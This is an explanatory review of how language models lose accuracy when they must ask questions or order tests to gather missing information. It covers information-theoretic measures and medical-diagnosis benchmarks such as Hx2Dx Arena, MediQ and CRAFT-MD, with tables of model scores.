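# How language models perform when they must ask or act to obtain missing information

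## Passive and active tasks, and how the difference between them is measured

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text. Researchers compare them mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. Most benchmarks supply every fact needed to solve each problem, so the score reflects how well a model reasons over facts it is given. People increasingly use the models for work in which nobody has gathered the facts yet. A smaller group of tests imitates that situation by withholding part of the information, which the model must get by asking a person, ordering a measurement, walking somewhere or trying something out.

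Medical diagnosis shows the difference well because the same case can be set as a passive or an active task. In *Hx2Dx*, Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In the passive form, the model reads the whole case at once (the patient's account of the illness, the physical findings, the laboratory values and the scans) and names a disease. In the active form, it reads one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming, and must get everything else by questioning a simulated patient and requesting examinations and tests. The disease and the recorded evidence are the same in both forms, which differ only in whether the model has to collect that evidence itself.

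The full-file version is a passive task, meaning that its prompt contains all the information needed to answer. The interview is an active task, meaning that some of the needed information is hidden and the model can get it only by asking questions or taking actions. *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between two kinds of reasoning. Passive tasks can be easy or hard. Proving a famous conjecture in number theory is a passive task, for example, because the conjecture's statement leaves nothing out.

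The hidden state is the set of facts that the model cannot see at the start. In the interview, it includes the disease, everything the patient could report and every result the tests would give. In a maze, it might be the position of the exit. An agent, which here means any system that chooses actions, works under partial observability when it sees only part of the state it acts in. In most of these tests, a simulated respondent holds the hidden facts and gives them out on request. The respondent is a program, usually another language model, that plays the patient, user or operator.

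### Ambiguous requests and underspecified ones

A request can leave a model short of information in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, it can be ambiguous, as "What was the company's profit last year?" is if the company's financial year differs from the calendar year. Each reading has a complete answer, but the model can't tell which one the speaker meant. Second, a request can be clear but omit a fact needed to answer it. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one, and asks how many she has now. The answer is x − 1, where x is the unstated number of eggs she started with.

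Li and colleagues call a problem underspecified when the stated facts and rules do not fix the value it asks for. This definition is strict enough for a computer to check, and it also determines which questions would help. In a problem about Janet's eggs, for example, asking how many she started with makes the problem solvable, while asking how many she ate adds no new information. The right clarifying question for an ambiguous request depends on the speaker's intentions, so it is much harder to score.

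Underspecification is also harder to notice. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, point out that the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas nothing in the wording shows that a fact is missing. A model can assume a likely value without saying so and answer confidently. Some missing facts are harmless. *LHAW* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, classifies missing facts by running the agents without them, and counts a fact as "outcome-critical" only if the agents consistently fail without it.

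Papers do not use "underspecified" and "ambiguous" consistently. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) calls its financial questions "underspecified" but computes a reference answer for each reading of a question, so the questions would be ambiguous by the definitions above.

### Belief, action, observation

In an active task, the agent begins with some idea of what the hidden state might be. It acts, observes the result, and revises that idea, repeating these steps until it stops and answers.

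The standard mathematical model of this loop is the partially observable Markov decision process. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, sets it out in full; when the hidden state stays put during the task, as a disease does during an interview, it simplifies a good deal. Write s for a possible hidden state and b(s) for the probability that the agent gives it. The whole set of these probabilities is the agent's belief. The agent takes an action a, such as a question, and receives an observation o, such as the reply. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

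b′(s) = P(o | s, a) × b(s) / P(o | b, a)

After each reply, the agent multiplies the old probability of each state by the chance that this state would have produced the reply, then divides by the overall chance of the reply so that the new probabilities add up to 1. States that made the reply likely become more probable, and the others become less probable. If the state can change between turns, as it does when a robot moves, the agent first estimates how its action has changed the state and then applies the same rule.

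A belief computed this way contains everything in the history that matters for the next choice, so an ideal agent could discard the transcript and keep only the probabilities. Language models work from the transcript and don't calculate these probabilities explicitly unless someone builds a system around them to do it. The formula serves as a standard for judging their behaviour.

In the test by Ravenda and colleagues, the model decides when to stop. At each turn it can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the encounter. After 50 turns it must give a diagnosis with the information it has.

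### How much a question is worth in bits

Choosing a good question requires some measure of how much it is likely to teach. The usual one starts from entropy, which expresses the uncertainty in a belief as a number of bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

Entropy is zero when one state has probability 1. With four equally likely candidates it is 2 bits. Expected information gain is the average amount by which an action should lower the entropy, taken over the replies it might bring:

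EIG(a) = H(b) − Σ P(o | b, a) × H(b′)

Here b′ is the belief that would follow reply o. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) traces the idea to work Lindley published in 1956.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a guessing game in which the player knows only that a hidden animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking "Is it warm-blooded?" leaves two candidates whatever the reply, so the entropy falls to 1 bit and the gain is 1 bit. Asking "Does it have gills?" identifies the animal a quarter of the time, leaving no uncertainty. The rest of the time it leaves three candidates, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. The average remaining entropy is 0.75 × 1.58, or about 1.19 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits. Asking "Can it swim?" gains nothing because the player already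 knows the answer.

With four candidates, a player who halves the set each time always finishes in two questions. One who tests the animals one at a time needs between one and three questions, or 2.25 on average. The difference grows with the number of candidates. With a thousand, halving takes about ten questions, while testing one at a time takes about five hundred on average.

When replies are always truthful and exact, the information gained from a question equals the entropy of its reply. The best question is therefore the one whose answer the agent is least able to predict, and a yes/no question can yield at most 1 bit. If replies are sometimes wrong, the gain is less than the entropy of the reply.

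### When it pays to look

Bits measure uncertainty, but not how much resolving it would help the agent achieve its goal. Decision theory measures this with the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to be if the agent learns a fact before deciding. Wei uses Ronald Howard's 1966 definition, the reward a decision-maker would give up to have the uncertainty resolved.

The usual example is the T-maze, a corridor that ends in a left arm and a right arm. One arm contains a reward of 1, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. An agent that picks an arm without checking the cue gets 0.5 on average, while one that checks it first always gets 1, minus any penalty for the visit. The cue therefore raises the average reward by 0.5 before any penalty, so checking it is worthwhile if the penalty is less than 0.5. If the cue were correct only 80% of the time, it would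 raise the average reward by 0.3.

*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) tracks the agent's belief about where the reward is in a version of this maze. The belief starts at 0.5 for each arm. At the cue, it rises to 1 for one arm, a gain of 1 bit. After that, the agent can learn nothing more about the reward's location, so it should stop looking and go to that arm.

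Before costs, information never has negative value for an agent that decides optimally, since at worst the new fact changes nothing. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (van de Laar, Koudahl and de Vries, 2024) introduces a cost by adding a second agent that sells access to a cue for a share of the buyer's chance of reward. Over 30 rounds, the seller mostly settled on leaving the buyer the smallest share the buyer was likely to accept.

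Information is also useless to an agent that cannot remember it. In the maze simulations of *More Than Irrational* (2025), an agent with perfect memory looks at the cue object once and walks to the matching arm. An agent with a 70% chance of forgetting learns to go back and check the cue. An agent with no memory learns to guess without exploring, which is sensible given its limitation.

A question that provides more information, measured in bits, is not always more useful. In the four-animal example, if the player can ask only one question before guessing, "Is it warm-blooded?" leaves two candidates, so the guess is right half the time. "Does it have gills?" provides fewer bits. It identifies the animal a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three candidates, but the overall chance of guessing right is also one half. If the player can ask a second question, starting with "Is it warm-blooded?"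 guarantees success, while starting with "Does it have gills?" gives a 75% chance. Wei warns agent designers that if the reward for gaining information is too large relative to the reward for the task, the agent may keep collecting facts and neglect the task.

### The same cases under two conditions

Suppose a model diagnoses 50% of patients correctly by interview. The figure alone does not reveal whether the model lacks medical knowledge or asks poor questions. The remedy is a matched comparison: the same model takes the same cases twice. In the full-information condition (papers also call it static or all-info) it receives the hidden facts at the outset. In the interactive condition it must obtain them itself. Ravenda and colleagues call the difference the gathering loss:

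gathering loss = accuracy with full information − accuracy when the model gathers

If the model that scored 50% by interview scores 80% from the full file, its gathering loss is 30 percentage points. If it scored 52% from the file, the loss would be only 2 points, and it would be weak at medicine rather than at interviewing. Ravenda and colleagues treat the full-information score as an upper bound on what the model could achieve by interview. That is a reasonable working assumption, though a long file might distract a model that would have done well with a few relevant findings.

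The T-maze allows a clean comparison of passive and active tasks. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) trained small agents on a passive version, where the agent starts on the square with the cue, and an active version, where it starts one step away and must go and look at the cue. The best possible score is 1.0 in both. Agents built on the transformer, the network design that language models use, solved passive mazes that required them to remember the cue for 1,500 steps, but failed the active version once it stretched to 250 steps. Their memory was clearly good enough, and Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to learning. The detour is rewarded only at the very end, so training has trouble connecting the reward with the step that earned it. These were small purpose-built agents, so the result does not carry over directly to language models, but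 it does show that an agent can do well on a passive task and still fail the active version.

Interpreting a gathering loss also requires knowing how the model scores on the opening information alone, because it can often guess the answer from that. Huang and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on three sets of multiple-choice medical questions without letting it ask anything. It scored between 58% and 69% with only the opening information, and between 86% and 91% with the full information. An interactive score of 65% on such questions could therefore mean that the interview contributed almost nothing.

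The difference in format also complicates the comparison, because an interview is a long exchange while a case file is a single prompt. Huang and colleagues cite work by Philippe Laban and others in which models did worse when they received complete instructions in pieces over several turns. Some of the measured loss in performance when models must gather information may therefore come from the conversational format, even when the conversation includes the right facts.

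### Where an active task goes wrong

A gathering loss is a single number that several different mistakes can produce. For example, the agent may not notice that anything is missing and answer from the opening sentence. *MATE* (2026) tests for this mistake in a T-maze by showing the agent a false cue at the start, so an agent that looks no further walks to the wrong arm.

An agent that notices that information is missing may still ask for the wrong thing. Doctors call one form of this anchoring, where the interviewer pursues an early suspicion and never seeks the finding that would refute it. An agent may also ask good questions but stop before it has enough facts to settle the answer, which doctors call premature closure. Finally, an agent can collect everything it needs and misinterpret it.

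Final accuracy does not distinguish between these mistakes. Huang and colleagues therefore also record whether the facts a model collected were enough to determine the answer. If they were enough and the answer is wrong, the model misinterpreted them. Another method is transcript transfer, in which researchers give one model's finished interview to other models and ask each for a conclusion. The models all work from the same evidence, so differences between their conclusions cannot come from the questioning.

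### What a perfect agent would lose

Even flawless questioning leaves some loss when questions are limited or penalized. In the animal example with a single yes/no question, the best possible questioner is right half the time, while a player who is told the answer's traits at the outset is always right. Training cannot reduce this gathering loss of 50 points. In a T-maze where visiting the cue carries a penalty of 0.2, the best agent earns 0.8, less than an agent that knew the correct arm from the start.

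The same holds for an interview with a limited number of turns, or for a patient whose decisive symptom no sensible doctor would have asked about. A loss of 30 points might reflect poor questioning or the difficulty of the interview. Distinguishing the two requires a baseline, which can be the score of an optimal strategy if the task is small enough to compute one, and otherwise the score of competent people under the same limits. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, gave people the same puzzles as the models. Outside the laboratory, the allowance for the task's difficulty has to be larger still. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, their problems assign the same cost to every question and always contain enough obtainable facts to settle the answer, whereas in practice a biopsy costs more than a question about diet, and sometimes no available evidence can supply the missing information.

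## Interviewing a simulated patient: 1,000 hospital cases tested two ways

Several earlier tests, including AMIE, AgentClinic, CRAFT-MD and MediQ, had put language models into simulated consultations. In Hx2Dx Arena, which Ravenda and colleagues released in November 2026, seven models worked through all 1,000 cases both by interviewing a simulated patient and by reading the full file. Hx and Dx are doctors' abbreviations for a patient's history and a diagnosis.

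### From a published case to an interview

The cases come from reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between September 1992 and June 2026. Each report follows a real patient from first complaint to final diagnosis, often confirmed by a biopsy or another definitive test. Ravenda and colleagues left out patients who could not speak for themselves, such as those in a coma, because a relative or an old medical record would have had to answer for them.

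They split each report into four parts. The referral is a single sentence that opens the interview. The patient script contains what the patient could plausibly report: symptoms and when they began, past illnesses, medicines, allergies, and family and social history. The registry lists every examination and test in the report with its result. It keeps images as images, so a model that orders a chest X-ray has to interpret the image. The reference diagnosis is the treating doctors' final diagnosis, used only for grading.

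For example, a report might describe a 52-year-old man who has been coughing and short of breath for three months. The referral would contain little more than that. His script would mention, among many other things, that he keeps pigeons, and the registry would include a lung scan and a blood test for antibodies to pigeon proteins. The reference diagnosis would be hypersensitivity pneumonitis, an allergic inflammation of the lungs. A model would learn about the pigeons only if it asked about pets or hobbies.

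When the model under test asks a question, one program answers as the patient, using only the script. When the model requests an examination or test, another program looks up the result in the registry. If the treating doctors never performed it, the program reports that the result is unavailable. Neither program is supposed to invent findings. Ravenda and colleagues set the 50-turn limit to stop models from succeeding by ordering every possible test.

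The simulated patient answers briefly, in everyday language, and volunteers nothing. If it answered "What brings you here?" with most of its script, models would get the information without having to ask for it, and the test would favor those that ask few questions. Medical schools examine students the same way, using actors who follow a script.

In the full-information condition, the model receives one prompt containing the referral, the whole script and the whole registry, including the images, but not the reference diagnosis or the report's discussion of it. In both conditions, an examiner program grades the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A partially correct answer identifies the right category or mechanism of disease but not the specific disease. The main accuracy figures count partially correct answers as successes.

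### Seven models, two conditions

| Model | Full file (%) | Own interview (%) | Gathering loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9 | 47.4 | 36.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7 | 54.4 | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1 | 50.3 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7 | 38.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | 23.6 | 34.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1 | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1 | 25.7 | 29.4 |

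All seven models did worse by interview than with the full file, and each drop was statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna scored highest with the full file but came third by interview, behind GLM 5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so a hospital that chose a model by its full-file score would not have picked the best interviewer.

GPT-6 Luna lost the most points, but the smallest models lost a larger share of their scores with the full file. Ministral 8B lost 34.2 of its 56.1 points, or 61%, while GPT-6 Luna lost 44% and GLM 5.3 Flash 32%.

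### Giving every model the same interview

To separate poor questioning from poor interpretation, Ravenda and colleagues used transcript transfer, a method that researchers have also applied to the game Twenty Questions. They took the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, removed its diagnoses, and asked every model to diagnose each case. Each model received GLM's questions and test requests as if it had made them itself. The transcripts included the images and GLM's descriptions of them, but not its private reasoning.

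| Model | Own interview (%) | GLM's interview (%) | Full file (%) | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.6 | 48.0 | 57.9 | 71% |
| Ministral 8B | 21.9 | 45.9 | 56.1 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.7 | 44.9 | 55.1 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 38.5 | 52.2 | 74.7 | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 47.4 | 56.3 | 83.9 | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 50.3 | 54.1 | 75.1 | 15% |

Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell 34.3 points when it had to interview the patient itself. When it worked from GLM's better interviews instead, it recovered most of that loss (24.4 points), which doubled its accuracy with no change to its medical knowledge.

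The split is very different for GPT-6 Luna, which lost 36.5 points. It recovered 8.9 of them when it worked from GLM's interviews, and the other 27.6 remained missing. It scored slightly higher on those interviews than GLM did (56.3% against 54.4%), though the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-6 Luna seems to interpret an interview about as well as GLM, so its lower score on its own interviews points to weaker questioning. However, using the best available questions recovered only about a quarter of its loss.

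Ravenda and colleagues attribute the remaining points to evidence that GLM also failed to obtain. The scores of the four strongest models support this explanation. They ranged from 74.7% to 83.9% on the full file but all fell between 52.2% and 56.3% on GLM's interviews, as one would expect if the interviews lacked the facts needed to settle many of the cases.

The transfer does not prove that missing evidence caused the lower scores. The full file is a single prompt, while the transferred interview is a conversation of up to 50 turns, and models often do worse when information arrives over many turns. A further experiment could rewrite GLM's findings as an ordinary case file and test the models on that. If GPT-6 Luna still scored about 56%, the missing evidence would be the cause, whereas a much higher score would point to the conversational format.

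The weaker models' large gains also call for caution, because GLM's written descriptions of the images do part of the interpreting for them. Its questions can also hint at the suspected diagnosis, as when the doctor in a transcript asks about birds and then orders a test for pigeon antibodies. Llama 4 Scout may therefore have received some of GLM's diagnostic reasoning along with the evidence it collected.

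### Anchoring and premature closure

Ravenda and colleagues describe the failed interviews in terms of premature closure, or stopping too soon, and anchoring on an early suspicion. Doctors often make both errors. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* describes an analysis of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, three quarters of which involved faulty thinking, and names premature closure as the most common reason for such mistakes among physicians. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, clinicians who anchored while treating simulated patients took longer to reach the right diagnosis and were more prone to premature closure.

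*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of anchoring by a language model in another interactive test. The patient had drunk hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3 model fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests for a total of $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. Nori and colleagues also ran o3 in a system that made it play a panel of five doctors, one of whom had to challenge the leading diagnosis. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

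Such errors are harder to count than to illustrate. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to planning long-term treatment, and each round made new kinds of tests available. Of the diagnoses that were wrong or incomplete after the first round, 65.6% were still wrong or incomplete after the third. Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. However, the third round required a much more specific diagnosis, so a model could improve its answer and still be marked wrong or incomplete. About half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round also lost full credit by the third, mostly because the model kept the right disease but could not name its subtype.

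Braitsch and colleagues have more direct evidence for premature closure. Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when the genetic results that decide treatment became available. Some requested one or two items and then answered. The researchers acknowledge that the length of the conversation by then may have contributed.

Models also commit too early when a single message leaves out something important. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five models health questions that doctors had judged to need more context. The models gave specific guidance anyway in 73% to 96% of cases when nothing in the question suggested danger, and in 5% to 36% when the question contained signs of an emergency. Telling the models to ask, abstain or refer the patient onward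 when unsure lowered premature closure by only 4 to 8 points across the full set of 861 questions.

### Longer interviews were not more accurate

In Hx2Dx Arena, most models' interviews were slightly longer when they ended in a wrong diagnosis, typically by one to a few turns, and included about one more test. This suggests that stopping early was not the main problem. Across models, accuracy also showed no clear link with interview length. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all of their 50 turns, yet their accuracy differed by almost 22 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout both stopped after roughly 20 to 25 turns, and their scores differed by 15 points.

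Ravenda and colleagues conclude that success depends on how well each question separates the competing diagnoses. The comparison within each model is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because difficult cases probably take longer and also go wrong more often, so extra questions could help and still be more common in the failures. GLM 5.3 Flash, the most accurate model, also ordered markedly more tests than any other. In the blood-cancer cases, models that obtained a larger share of the available information scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.69.

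These findings are compatible because a model can use 50 turns without learning the facts it needs, if it asks questions whose answers change nothing or orders tests that the hospital never ran. GPT-6 Luna usually ran close to the turn limit, so stopping too soon can hardly explain its failures. It may even have failed some cases because it ran out of turns.

Accuracy also varied by specialty. Averaged over the seven models, it was lowest in lung medicine, at 26.9% across 55 cases. Surgery, dermatology and rheumatology were also below average. The three largest groups (infectious diseases, cancer and blood disorders) were all close to 36%. Endocrinology and psychiatry reached about 51%, and obstetrics and gynaecology 58%, though two of these three groups had fewer than 20 cases.

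Ravenda and colleagues suggest that a specialty is hard when the opening complaint gives little hint of the decisive evidence. Diagnosing lung disease often depends on scans, breathing tests or exposures at work and at home, as with the imagined pigeon keeper, while a referral that mentions pregnancy narrows the possibilities at once. The explanation is plausible, but these are interview scores, which don't show how much accuracy was lost because the model had to gather the information itself. Lung cases could be harder even with the full file.

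### How much of the loss is really questioning?

The main objection is that the full file includes biopsies, cultures and genetic tests, some of which practically state the diagnosis, as Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge. The interviewing models could have requested every one of those tests, so failing to order the decisive biopsy is a failure to gather information. But ordering the right test requires already suspecting the disease. The full file shows, for example, that someone ordered a pigeon-antibody test, which gives the model part of the treating doctors' reasoning as well as their results.

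Case reports also carry a less obvious kind of hindsight, because their authors know the diagnosis when they choose what to include. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) estimated the possible size of this effect using emergency admissions to an American hospital. Four models correctly diagnosed 25.4% of cases from a reconstruction of the records available when the patient arrived, and 45.3% from the history in the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. Deleting disease names did not change the gap. Part of the gap is legitimate because the arrival records lacked the patient's own account of the illness, so Zhu and colleagues treat the 20 points as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

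Both conditions of Hx2Dx Arena draw on text that doctors wrote afterwards, so hindsight probably raises both scores. It may raise the full-file score more, because that prompt shows the whole selection of findings at once. The gathering loss would then overstate the effect of poor questioning. Hindsight probably affects the ranking of the interviewers less. When Zhu and colleagues gave six interactive agents the more revealing texts, every score rose but the order barely changed.

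Counting partially correct answers as successes matters most for the weak models. Ravenda and colleagues argue that the journal's diagnoses are often extremely specific, and that the right category of disease is enough to direct a patient to the right specialist and further tests. Under strict scoring, interview scores fall from 54.4% to 36.6% for GLM 5.3 Flash, from 47.4% to 27.6% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 23.6% to 7.7% for Llama 4 Scout. The order of the top four stays the same. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 468 other cases under both conditions and counted only exact diagnoses. All 15 did worse when they had to gather the evidence, by 12.75 points on average. That is a much smaller loss than in Hx2Dx Arena, so it seems more certain that models lose accuracy than how much they lose.

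One small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, plays the patient, looks up the test results and grades the diagnoses, and it is also one of the seven models under test. Ravenda and colleagues rely on the design to limit errors. The patient program has no access to the diagnosis, and the results program only retrieves what the registry contains. If the grading is generally too strict or too lenient, the effect should partly cancel out when one condition's score is subtracted from the other's. Mistakes by the simulated patient are more worrying because they affect only the interview and so do not cancel out.

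Evidence is mixed on how much it matters which model plays the patient. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), changing that model shifted diagnostic accuracy by no more than 2 points over 100 cases, but Zhu and colleagues cite an audit in which such a change shifted scores substantially. Nori and colleagues had doctors review 508 replies from their simulated patient. The doctors flagged eight, but decided after discussion that none had leaked the diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues report no comparable check.

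Replying that a test is unavailable can also give the interviewer clues. In a pilot, Nori and colleagues found that the interviewer could tell from these replies which lines of inquiry were off track, so they switched to generating plausible results. Ravenda and colleagues preferred to avoid invented findings. If their "unavailable" replies do give clues, they would help the interviewer and make the loss from having to gather information look smaller.

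Some of the older cases may also have been in the models' training data. Ravenda and colleagues argue that the interview reduces this problem because the model never sees the whole case. But this makes the comparison with the full file less fair, since a model is more likely to recognize a famous case from the complete file than from one sentence. They suggest comparing older and newer cases to measure the effect. Nori and colleagues did this with interviews based on cases from the same journal. Models did at least as well on the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, as on older ones. This suggests that memory does little to raise interview scores, but it doesn't show how much memory helps when the model sees the full file.

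The seven models are also far from the best available. GPT-6 Luna is the cheap lower tier of OpenAI's range, below Sol and the flagship Astra (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Ravenda and colleagues accept that larger reasoning models need testing before anyone can generalize. Some evidence suggests that stronger models would interview better. In the blood-cancer test, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its initially wrong or incomplete diagnoses by the final round, while the much weaker Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

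No doctors took the Hx2Dx cases, so we don't know how much lower a competent human would score when interviewing than when reading the full file. In the nearest comparison, Nori and colleagues had 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists interview a simulator about recent cases from the same journal, without search engines or help from colleagues. The doctors averaged 19.9%, while o3 scored 78.6% on the larger set from which their cases were drawn. These figures aren't comparable with those from Hx2Dx Arena, because the opening information, rules and grading all differed. The doctors also never received the full files, so their low score could reflect the rarity of the diseases as much as the difficulty of finding the right question.

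## Other studies of diagnostic dialogue, including tests with doctors and real patients

Researchers had measured similar losses before Hx2Dx Arena, with older models and mostly easier cases. Some of their experiments cover what that larger test did not, such as how a model does if it asks nothing or if its interview is rewritten as an ordinary case summary. A few included doctors or members of the public in the conversation, with mixed results.

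### MediQ: permission to ask

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) converted multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and 140 skin cases into interviews. The model starts with the question, the answer options, and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A simulated patient has the rest of the record as a list of single facts and answers each of the model's questions by selecting the relevant ones.

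The exam questions produced these scores (percentages of correct answers):

| Model | No patient facts | Opening facts only | Allowed to ask | Best questioning method | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.2 | 54.5 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.3 | 58.5 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.7 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.4 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 45.8 | 68.1 |

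GPT-4's gathering loss was 24.3 points, and it scored less than a point higher when it could ask questions than when it answered immediately. The other three models did worse when they could ask, and Llama 3 8B scored lower than it did with no patient facts at all. On the skin cases, the two larger models did better when they could ask, with GPT-4 rising from 67.9% to 73.6% and Llama 3 70B gaining slightly.

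In most cases no model asked anything. When the models did ask, they often repeated questions or asked for facts that the record didn't contain. *MediQ* took GPT-3.5's interviews, deleted the repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose 5.7 points, to slightly above its score on the opening facts alone. The interviews had therefore collected useful information, but GPT-3.5 couldn't use it in a cluttered conversation.

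The best questioning method makes the model decide at each turn whether it knows enough. The model rates its confidence on a five-point scale and explains the rating. It does this three times, and if the average rating is below a threshold, it asks another question with its explanation in view. For GPT-4, this closed 46% of the gap between its score with only the opening facts and its score with the full record. The explanations helped mainly by improving the questions, and did little to help the model decide when to stop. The published scores use the best threshold found for each method, which probably inflates them a little.

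The answer options are the main weakness of this test. GPT-4 got 42.2% right without knowing anything about the patient, and later work found that models can answer many of the items without asking any questions. Researchers still use the framework to compare how well models ask questions. *ALFA* (2025), for instance, changes only the model that writes the questions and leaves the parts that decide when to stop and what to answer the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the questions.

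### CRAFT-MD: the same interview as a summary

*An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRAFT-MD, which covers 2,000 cases in 12 specialties. Most come from the same licensing exams, and 200 are skin cases, half of them newly written. The model is prompted to ask about symptoms, medical history, medicines and family history until it is confident.

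With four answer options, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82.0% when it read the written case to 62.7% when it had to gather the information by interview. Without options, as in medical practice, its accuracy fell from 48.6% to 26.4%. The other three models were also less accurate by interview, both with and without options.

GPT-4's questions improved its diagnoses. It scored 52.0% with answer options and 13.3% without them when it had only the patient's first description of the symptoms. Interviewing the patient doubled its accuracy on open-ended diagnosis. GPT-4 was explicitly told to keep asking questions, which may explain the contrast with *MediQ*, where models could answer without asking and usually did.

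Johri and colleagues also tested the models on a one-paragraph summary of each conversation, containing only what the patient had revealed. Hx2Dx Arena has no such check on the effect of the conversational format. With answer options, the summary recovered 4.2 of the 19.3 points GPT-4 had lost. Without them, it recovered 0.8 of 22.2, which was not statistically significant. The conversational format therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of GPT-4's loss, and the rest presumably comes from facts that never came out in the interview. For Mistral 7B, the summary recovered about 40% of the loss with answer options and none without them.

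Dermatologists reviewed 180 of the conversations about skin disease. They judged that GPT-4 had taken a complete relevant history in 71% of its interviews, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for Mistral. The evidence pointed to a single most likely disease by the end of only 53% of GPT-4's conversations. The dermatologists scored 86% on the written skin cases with answer options and 87% without them. They didn't interview anyone, so these scores don't show how much accuracy a specialist loses by having to ask for information.

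*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the CRAFT-MD method to neurosurgery board questions and also found a drop in accuracy. Models several generations newer than those in the original study have far more medical knowledge, but they still lose accuracy on the same cases when they must gather the information by interview. In a 2026 test using CRAFT-MD's skin cases without answer options, GPT-5 scored 93.5% with the full record and 75.0% by interview.

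### Counting the evidence a model obtains

That 2026 test comes from *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026), which used 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five collections. They include the skin cases, exam-style cases from AgentClinic (a simulated clinic released in 2024), hospital records, difficult published cases and rare diseases.

A language model splits each case into small, self-contained facts, such as "the rash began three days ago" or a single laboratory result. As in Hx2Dx Arena, separate programs play the patient and return test results, but here the patient reveals at most two facts per answer. The doctor model has 16 turns. Because every reply draws on listed facts, a computer can count what the interview uncovered:

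coverage = relevant facts obtained / all relevant facts in the case

A model that obtains 10 of a case's 25 relevant facts has 40% coverage. GPT-5-mini scored within 2.5 points of its original result when it read the facts joined together, so splitting the cases into separate facts did not make them harder to solve.

Ten models attempted every case in both conditions. Their average accuracy fell from 52.8% with full information to 33.0% when they had to gather it by interview, a gathering loss of 19.8 points. The table shows results for eight of them, averaged over the five collections.

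| Model | Full information (%) | Interview (%) | Gathering loss (points) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.0 | 56.8 | 24.2 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.9 | 40.7 | 34.2 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 24.3 | 56.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 67.2 | 45.5 | 21.7 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.1 | 32.2 | 18.9 | 49.4 |
| Meditron3 8B | 37.9 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.5 | 22.3 | 14.2 | 50.1 |
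| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9 | 26.5 | 9.4 | 53.0 |

GPT-5-mini came second with full information but fell behind DeepSeek and GLM when it had to interview the patient. It also obtained less of the evidence than either. Meditron3 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on clinical text. That training raised its full-information score by 2 points but cut its interview score by more than half. Llama obtained 53.0% of the evidence and Meditron3 obtained 29.7%, so the extra medical training seems to have made the model worse at asking questions.

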